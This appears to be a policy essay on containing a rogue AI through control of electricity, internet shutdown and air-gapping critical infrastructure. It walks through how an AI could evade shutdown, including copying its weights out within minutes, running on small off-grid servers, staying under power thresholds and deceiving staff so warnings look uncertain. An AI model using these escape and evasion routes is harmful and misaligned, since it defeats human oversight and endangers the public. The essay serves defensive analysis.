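How much control electricity gives depends on how much computing the attacker needs. Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its DGX H200, a server with eight H200 chips. If cooling and other losses add 20%, each server needs 12.2 kilowatts.

Suppose also that training a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Finishing in 90 days would take about 160,000 chips, in 20,000 servers. Suppose, finally, that one server can run 50 copies of the finished model at once. This is the least certain figure, because it depends on the model's size and how fast each copy has to work.

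| Task | Servers | Power | Compared with the 75-megawatt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model in 90 days | 20,100 | 246 megawatts | 3.3 times |
| Run a million copies | 20,000 | 245 megawatts | 3.3 times |
| Run a hundred copies | 2 | 24 kilowatts | One three-thousandth |

Anyone who trained the model or ran a million copies at one site would need a connection that a grid operator has to plan years ahead. A hundred copies could run on two servers in a house, because an American home with a 200-amp supply can draw up to 48 kilowatts. A diesel generator could also power the servers on roughly a drum of fuel a day.

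Even if every copy needed its own server, a hundred copies would use only 1.2 megawatts, a sixtieth of the threshold. A utility might notice a house that drew 24 kilowatts day and night, about twenty times the American average, but that load would not attract attention in a workshop or an office building.

Control of electricity limits the scale of an attack much more than its quality. A hundred copies can do much less than a million. They could not examine every small town's water controllers in an afternoon, but they might still be able to empty a cryptocurrency wallet or spend months befriending the maintainer of widely used software.

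### Ways around the switch

Developers already have commercial reasons to avoid the grid. Some in Texas are building their own gas-fired power plants for data centres because a grid connection takes so long, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. Kern mentions a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection. ERCOT says sites like this would generally fall outside its connection process, though they may still have to register with the state.

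If a data centre generates its own electricity with a gas turbine, control over its supply shifts to the pipeline company. A large plant can't store much gas, so the company could stop it by closing a valve. But Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT no authority over that valve, and a government that wanted the valve closed would need another law and different people to carry out the order.

Operators can also divide the work among smaller sites. Ten sites of 24.5 megawatts could run the million copies, and each would fall below the 25-megawatt threshold of ERCOT's August inquiry. Medium-sized sites are already common. In April ERCOT knew of 157 planned data centres and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 megawatts, averaging about 56. Copies of a model can work separately, so little is lost by spreading them across sites. Training is harder to split because the chips have to exchange results constantly,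 but a developer willing to wait could train the same model at a single 74-megawatt site in about ten months.

If the sites are in several countries, no single government can switch them all off. A threshold in megawatts also weakens with time, for the same reason that a limit on the number of chips does. If efficiency tripled every year, a million copies of an equally capable model would need only 9 megawatts after three years. Computing still uses far more energy than Landauer's bound, the theoretical minimum, so the bound would not prevent this.

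The grid's controls are another weakness. The equipment that lets a utility disconnect a data centre is operational technology, like the breakers that hackers opened in Ukraine in 2015. An attacker who took it over could keep a breaker closed while the control room's screen showed it open, or cut off the defenders' data centres. An attacker would have much less to manipulate if a crew drove to the substation, opened a disconnect switch by hand and padlocked it. Software can't close a switch that has no motor, though a forged order might persuade the crew to go back and close it.

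### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

Disconnecting particular data centres would not be enough to stop an AI system that had copied itself to computers around the world. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the RAND work about Alice, Bob and AIvan, examined three more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): high-altitude nuclear explosions to knock out electricity and electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI systems to hunt the rogue one. He found that all three carried serious risks and might not work.

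A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which drives damaging currents through power lines and circuits. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. The pulse would do great harm to hospitals, water pumps and food supplies, and damaged transformers can take years to replace. Yet it might leave a small server working in a metal-walled room with its own generator. In the example above, the pulse would be more likely to stop the million copies than the hundred, and an ordinary breaker could have stopped the million with far less harm.

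Shutting down the internet would keep separated copies from coordinating or spreading further, but it would not stop any computer from running. The internet has no central switch, because it consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks that pass traffic to one another. Governments have cut off their own countries, as Egypt did for several days in 2011, but a global shutdown would need nearly all of them to act together. Those governments would then have to manage without online payments or most of their usual ways of talking to each other.

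An AI built to hunt the rogue system would do less direct damage, but it would reintroduce the problem of capability lag, because it would have to find and defeat that system. The defenders would also have to be sure they could control the hunting AI.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the vulnerability of data centres much earlier. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state would hold back from seeking a decisive advantage through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in training. If that failed, a rival might launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The paper recommends building data centres away from cities,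 so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The physical part of the threat is plausible, because a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is visible from space and depends on equipment that stands in the open. In 2013 somebody with a rifle disabled 17 transformers at a substation in California in less than twenty minutes. The grid operator avoided a blackout by rerouting power. A data centre with a single substation could not do that, and running a more capable AI would not protect its transformers from gunfire.

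It is much less clear whether states could tell when to carry out the threat. Satellites can show that a site is growing, but not that its researchers have found a method that needs a tenth of the computing power. A government might act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over an ordinary commercial project if it acted on suspicion. It might also be reluctant to bomb anything if its rival had nuclear weapons.

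Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere, so the rival could resume work at another site. The more seriously states took the threat, the more reason they would have to spread their computing out or put it underground, which would make it harder to switch off in an emergency. Such deterrence seems most useful against a huge, unfinished training project. It is of little use once a capable model exists and runs on a few servers.

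### Who could cut the power in time

Cutting power also disables the defenders' AI. Many customers share a large data centre, so a data centre running a misbehaving system might also run the systems that a bank or an electricity company uses to detect break-ins. If officials blacked out a whole region, the defenders might lose hundreds of thousands of copies of their AI while an attacker with two servers and a generator kept running. Defenders could keep some AI systems at a separate site with its own electricity, though they would have to be confident that the attacker had not compromised those too. Protections that don't need AI, such as encryption of stored data or a mechanical relief valve, would still work.

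The decision to cut the power would have to be quick. If a model takes up a terabyte and the data centre's outgoing link carries 10 gigabits per second, the model could copy itself elsewhere in about 13 minutes. Batteries alone might keep it running that long after the grid connection was cut. Slower outgoing links would give people more time but would also slow ordinary work.

No official in Texas has a clear duty to act within those minutes. ERCOT's operators can order cuts quickly, but that authority is meant for electricity emergencies. The governor's pause took months to run its course and never applied to a data centre that was already operating. The site's owner can act fastest and needs no new law, but may be reluctant to interrupt paying customers on an uncertain warning. An AI system that could deceive the staff would have a strong incentive to make the warning look uncertain.

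The owner could settle this in advance by letting the shift supervisor press the emergency button without asking anyone. Interrupting the training run in the example would waste about $320,000 of computing per hour, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour, and would also lose any work done since the last saved copy.

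## How much infrastructure could run cut off from outside networks

The operator of a water plant or an electricity grid can cut its links to outside networks and try to keep it running without them. Since 2025, several governments have asked operators to prepare to keep essential services running this way for a long time, under the name CI Fortify (CI stands for critical infrastructure). Their guidance is therefore a useful test of how much infrastructure could rely on air gaps.

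In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, told operators to prepare to isolate their vital systems for three months while keeping critical services running. CISA launched an American version in May 2026 with the vaguer target of "weeks to months", according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*. The American planners assume that attackers already have some access to the industrial network and that outside help may not be available, according to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*.

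On 28 July, the day after Minnesota's water utilities found intruders in their controllers, the two agencies and their international partners published advice on how to isolate a system. CISA (2026) called physical isolation the most risk-effective solution.

### Six steps and a fictitious power company

The joint advice, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) sets it out, has six steps.

1. Identify the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver the service.
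2. Identify the customers who most need it, such as military bases and emergency services, and set a target in megawatts or gallons a day.
3. Sort the equipment into zones according to how critical it is and how exposed to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities.
5. Build points at which staff can physically disconnect those systems.
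6. Write a plan for disconnecting them, and test it on all of them together.

Mapping the connections is hard. An executive at the security company Elisity, quoted by longform.social, says most operators can't list the outside companies they are connected to. Some dependencies show up only after the outside connection is cut. For example, if the server that checks passwords is on the office network, nobody may be able to log in to the control room's computers. Contracts and licences can also hinder disconnection, and CISA has asked suppliers to identify the ones that do, according to TechInformed. Industrial software that has to contact its maker's licence server has much the same weakness as Petrie's proposed AI chips.

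The advice illustrates the last step with a fictitious electricity transmission company, which disconnects in five stages. It first blocks access to the industrial network for staff at home, then for staff in its offices. Next it cuts every link between the industrial network and its other computers. It then cuts the less important links to other industrial networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage.

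Disconnecting in stages avoids a lot of disruption if the threat builds up over weeks, as it might before a war. It looks much less suitable against a fast attacker. In Booz Allen's test, AI models once got from the outer defences to the control zone in about 16 minutes, which is too little time for a company that needs a meeting before each stage. An air gap has to be in place already to avoid relying on out-thinking the attacker, because creating one in time requires noticing the attack.

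Operators may also disconnect their systems when the attacker is already inside. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, raises this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. He sells the internal controls that he says operators also need, but his point is sound, since Stuxnet did its damage without further instructions. CI Fortify therefore also asks operators to keep offline backups and spare equipment so that they can rebuild an isolated system.

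### Cables, ciphers and settings

The joint advice treats some kinds of isolation as much stronger than others. The strongest is physical isolation, in which the vital systems share no switches, routers or computers with anything else, and nobody can control their backup generators from a less trusted network.

A company whose sites are hundreds of kilometres apart can come close to this if it owns the fibre between them. It can reserve a pair of fibres for its vital systems, or just one wavelength of light, since a fibre can carry several at once. If it doesn't own the fibre, it has to send its data over a telephone company's network, and the advice is to use strong encryption and treat the telephone company as "potentially hostile". The advice is also to encrypt with a separate device rather than rely on the encryption built into industrial equipment.

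Encryption can stop an attacker who controls the telephone network from reading or forging a command, but not from blocking it. An operator who depends on such a link therefore needs equipment that still works sensibly when no commands arrive, such as a pump that keeps running according to the pressure in its own pipe.

The weakest kind of isolation is a setting in software. A virtual local area network, or VLAN, makes one switch treat its sockets as if they belonged to separate networks. It costs almost nothing, but anyone who takes over the switch can undo it. The advice calls such divisions "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary measure.

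It also concedes that operators with internet-facing services or widely dispersed sites may not be able to physically isolate every site. These operators should strengthen the boundary of whatever has to stay connected and be ready to rebuild it quickly.

Isolation also creates risks. Isolated systems miss security updates, which become urgent when the systems reconnect, and outside experts can no longer see what is happening in them. The advice also includes a warning about infected USB drives. Staff will need USB drives more often once the network link has gone, and the computers that check them for malware may themselves be out of date. All 17 sets of malware in ESET's survey of air-gap attacks used USB drives, so badly run isolation could increase use of the route that attackers know best.

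### When people have had to manage by hand

An isolated control room can still operate its own pumps and breakers over its own cables, so being cut off doesn't necessarily mean working by hand. The Australian guidance of 2025 says the manual work will mostly be passing on information that used to cross the boundary automatically, such as meter readings for the billing department. Most well-known cases of manual working were harder, because an attack had damaged the control systems or the records themselves.

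The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid hit three regional electricity companies and disconnected about 30 substations. Crews restored power within about six hours. But the attackers had also overwritten the software in devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so workers still had to operate some breakers by hand more than two months later. The companies could do this because they had manual switches and crews who knew how to use them.

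In March 2019 ransomware locked computers throughout Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Its smelters kept running with more manual work. Output in the division that shapes aluminium into parts fell to about half its normal level in the first days and recovered over several weeks. Hydro put the cost for the first half of the year at 550 to 650 million kroner, or roughly $70 million.

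Hospitals have fared worse. Ascension, which ran about 140 American hospitals, lost access to its electronic patient records in a ransomware attack on 8 May 2024 and did not restore it everywhere until mid-June. Staff used paper for more than five weeks, and some hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere. Nurses told reporters about missing test results and near-misses with drug doses. Ascension lost $1.1 billion in the financial year that ended that June, and blamed the attack for part of the loss.

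Ascension's hospitals kept treating patients throughout the five weeks, but patients can die when hospitals operate this way. The health economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

Telephone networks have no manual mode. In July 2022 a faulty update at the Canadian company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for most of a day. Some couldn't reach emergency services, and debit-card payments failed across the country because the payment network depended on Rogers.

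### Six sectors compared

The durations in the table are rough judgements based on these episodes and on how each service works. Nobody has tested a whole sector cut off from outside networks for three months.

| Sector | What must communicate | What people can do by hand | How long it could run cut off | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety systems | Sensors and shutdown equipment inside the plant | Shut down the reactor and start cooling pumps | Months, but about a week on stored diesel if the grid fails too | American plants already isolate these systems |
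| Water | Tank levels, pressures and chlorine readings | Run pumps, turn valves, add chemicals | Days with normal staffing, months with extra staff | Manual operation in Minnesota, 2026 |
| Electricity transmission | Control rooms, substations, power stations and neighbouring grids | Switch breakers, agree output by telephone | Months on the company's own fibre, perhaps days entirely by hand | Ukraine, 2015, though on local grids |
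| Hospitals | Records, laboratories, pharmacies, ambulances | Most bedside care, with paper notes | Weeks, with cancelled treatment and more danger | Ascension, 2024 |
| Payments | Shops, banks and the systems that settle between them | Take cash | Days, until cash runs short | Canada, 2022, for less than a day |
| Telecommunications | Everything, since communication is the service | Almost nothing | Hours for most customers | Canada, 2022 |

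Power stations can respond to a shortage of electricity without receiving a message, because every generator on the grid slows down slightly when demand exceeds supply, which lowers the grid's frequency. On a 60-hertz grid, a power station with a common setting adds 2% of its full output when the frequency falls by 0.06 hertz. But the frequency doesn't show that a particular line is about to overload, so the control room still needs measurements from its substations.

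If the company's own communications failed as well, it would have to post people at its substations. Suppose it has 200 substations and wants somebody at each one day and night. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes about 4.2 full-time workers per substation, or 840 in total. At the $45 an hour assumed for the small water utility, three months would cost about $20 million. A large company could probably pay that, but it would have far more trouble finding 840 people who can be trusted to operate high-voltage breakers.

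Water utilities have the same problem on a smaller scale. BlackBerry gives the example, possibly invented, of a plant that cuts its connections and then has to add chemicals by hand and have a certified worker log the readings every two hours. Only three employees qualify, and one is out of state. The app for arranging shifts was on the network that the plant cut off, and two numbers on the printed call list no longer work. Even with all three present, each would have to work 56 hours a week, and they would have to do so for thirteen weeks to meet the Australian target.

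It is also hard for a water utility to serve its most important customers first. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that energy and transport companies can prioritize one customer's load or cargo over another's, while water systems aren't necessarily designed to do that. A hospital usually gets its water from the same main as the houses around it.

### Keeping a service safe and keeping it going

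When ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down 8,850 kilometres of fuel pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline was safe, but parts of the US east coast were short of fuel for a week. CI Fortify instead aims, as SecurityWeek puts it, to avoid a complete shutdown and find a reduced way of operating that can last.

Safety is much easier to protect by isolation than service is, because it usually depends on only a few local facts. A relief valve, for example, responds to the pressure beside it. Delivering a service requires information from elsewhere, such as how much water a town is using or which patient is allergic to penicillin.

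Whether a service can safely stop depends on the sector. A pipeline can stop for a week without directly hurting anyone. A reactor can also stop, as long as it is still cooled. Air traffic control can stop safely once every aircraft has landed, and on 11 September 2001 American controllers landed about 4,500 within a few hours. A water system cannot safely stop because low pressure risks contamination, and neither can an intensive-care ward.

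Designers can make the safe state less dependent on outside help, but buyers have to ask for it. Virginia Wright of Idaho National Laboratory has examined how requirements for limiting the damage from a break-in get lost when the US government buys equipment, according to the programme of a June 2026 conference, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An Undeclared War*.

### What CISA's assessments have found

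In 2026 CISA began testing operators' ability to isolate themselves, but it doesn't appear to have published any results. The first assessments focused on infrastructure that supports the military, including dams, radar and satellite communications, according to The National CIO Review's *CISA Launches CI Fortify to Strengthen National Infrastructure Security*. At an event in late September, when the assessments were still under way, officials said the lessons would go into later guidance. One CISA specialist said there that short, partial tests prove little: "until you test it for real on your whole system, you just don't know", MeriTalk reports. In October the agency was preparing discussion-based exercises for operators to run themselves, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*.

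Operators have also met online every month since June to share their experience, on topics that include a "Day Without SCADA", the software that monitors and controls remote equipment. The meetings are closed, according to NATA's *CISA Opens CI Fortify Technical Exchange Group* (2026), so outsiders may never learn the results of those days.

The nearest thing to a published result concerns detection. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test in which CISA's own hackers broke into two organisations. A water facility quickly isolated the intrusion and stopped it going further, while a government body failed to act on its alerts. The result is encouraging for that one water facility, but it doesn't show how long the facility could have run with its links cut.

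More evidence may be slow to arrive. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that CISA is ending six other free assessments because of its workload. *Does practice make perfect?* points out that few grid operators would allow a simulated attack on a live system, and describes exercises that instead used a separate power system on an island in New York.

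### Vaughan's short list

Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, wants to isolate a few systems permanently rather than plan to isolate many in a crisis. In a 2026 speech reported by the Czech magazine Computertrends, he proposed taking systems off public networks if a stranger who controlled them could endanger lives on a large scale. He listed the controls for electricity grids, water and sewage, along with national payment settlement, air traffic control, emergency dispatch centres and weapons command. He would leave everything else connected.

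Nothing could enter these systems from outside. They would communicate over private lines, and data could leave only through a one-way data diode, as at American nuclear plants. His other rule is that nobody may install AI inside them, because an air gap does not protect against an AI that the operator has put behind it. An AI outside could analyse readings sent out through the diode but could not control equipment such as valves.

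He argues for acting now because an expert used to need weeks to find the one badly configured machine in a network, and AI has removed that delay. This is close to Roth's point about scarce attackers. He concedes that Stuxnet got into Natanz, but says isolation would force attackers to use a person and a plan again. He also warns against assuming that critical systems are already isolated, citing a CISA report on election systems in which the "air gap" was often only an assumption and testers took full control within hours or days.

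Vaughan answers the objection about cost by noting that electricity companies own so much unused fibre that they rent it out. This is a good answer for electricity companies, but a town with six pumping stations and a contractor's modem at each has no spare fibre, and it faces the same costs that keep such utilities online now. He also likes that an operator can unplug a cable without anyone's permission. But Minnesota's utilities could have done that at any time, so some of the operators on his list would probably need money or a legal requirement to do so.

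Staffing is the more serious difficulty. The Australian guidance calls for only three months of isolation, and it acknowledges that some operators may struggle to isolate themselves completely with the staff they have. Vaughan proposes permanent isolation, which would have to cover weekends when a pump fails 40 kilometres away.

Some of the systems on his list also exist to take messages from outside. A dispatch centre, for example, is useless if nobody can telephone it. Payment settlement can run on private lines, but the banks on those lines also use email, which leaves them exposed to outside networks. In 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders through SWIFT, the private network that banks use for such messages. The network correctly delivered the orders, because they came from a genuine member, and the thieves stole $81 million.

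The ban on AI would reduce efficiency somewhat. Better forecasts can save fuel and prevent blackouts, so Vaughan is too quick to reply that critical systems are no place for innovation. Operators could keep most of that benefit by reading the model's advice and typing in the new settings themselves. But after a year of typing in good advice every day, an operator may stop checking it, and the model would then be more or less running the plant. A fixed limit in the controller that rejects any setting outside the safe range would be a more important safeguard than the operator's attention.

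### What could rest on isolation

Isolation can be the main protection for functions that stop something dangerous, such as reactor shutdown, turbine trips and limits on chemical dosing. These functions need little information from outside, and many plants already isolate them. The evidence for isolation is strongest here, and greater capability helps an attacker least.

Isolation could probably also protect the basic delivery of water and electricity, though only after years of work. Transmission companies with their own fibre are in the best position to isolate their systems. Large water utilities such as Cedar Rapids can do it too, and small ones could come close with data diodes and simple local controls if somebody paid for the equipment and the extra site visits. These services would run less efficiently, and each would still have to guard against attacks through USB drives, suppliers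 and its own staff.

Banks could settle payments with each other over a separate network, but they would also need other protections, because the banks themselves are connected to outside networks. Card payments, telephone networks and most hospital work can't rely on isolation for longer than a short emergency. They depend on encryption and on software with few flaws, so proofs like seL4's are more valuable to them than isolation.

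Even in those sectors, some equipment can run without a network. A hospital can't do without its records for long, but it can buy drug pumps that work offline and physically cannot deliver a drug faster than a certain rate.
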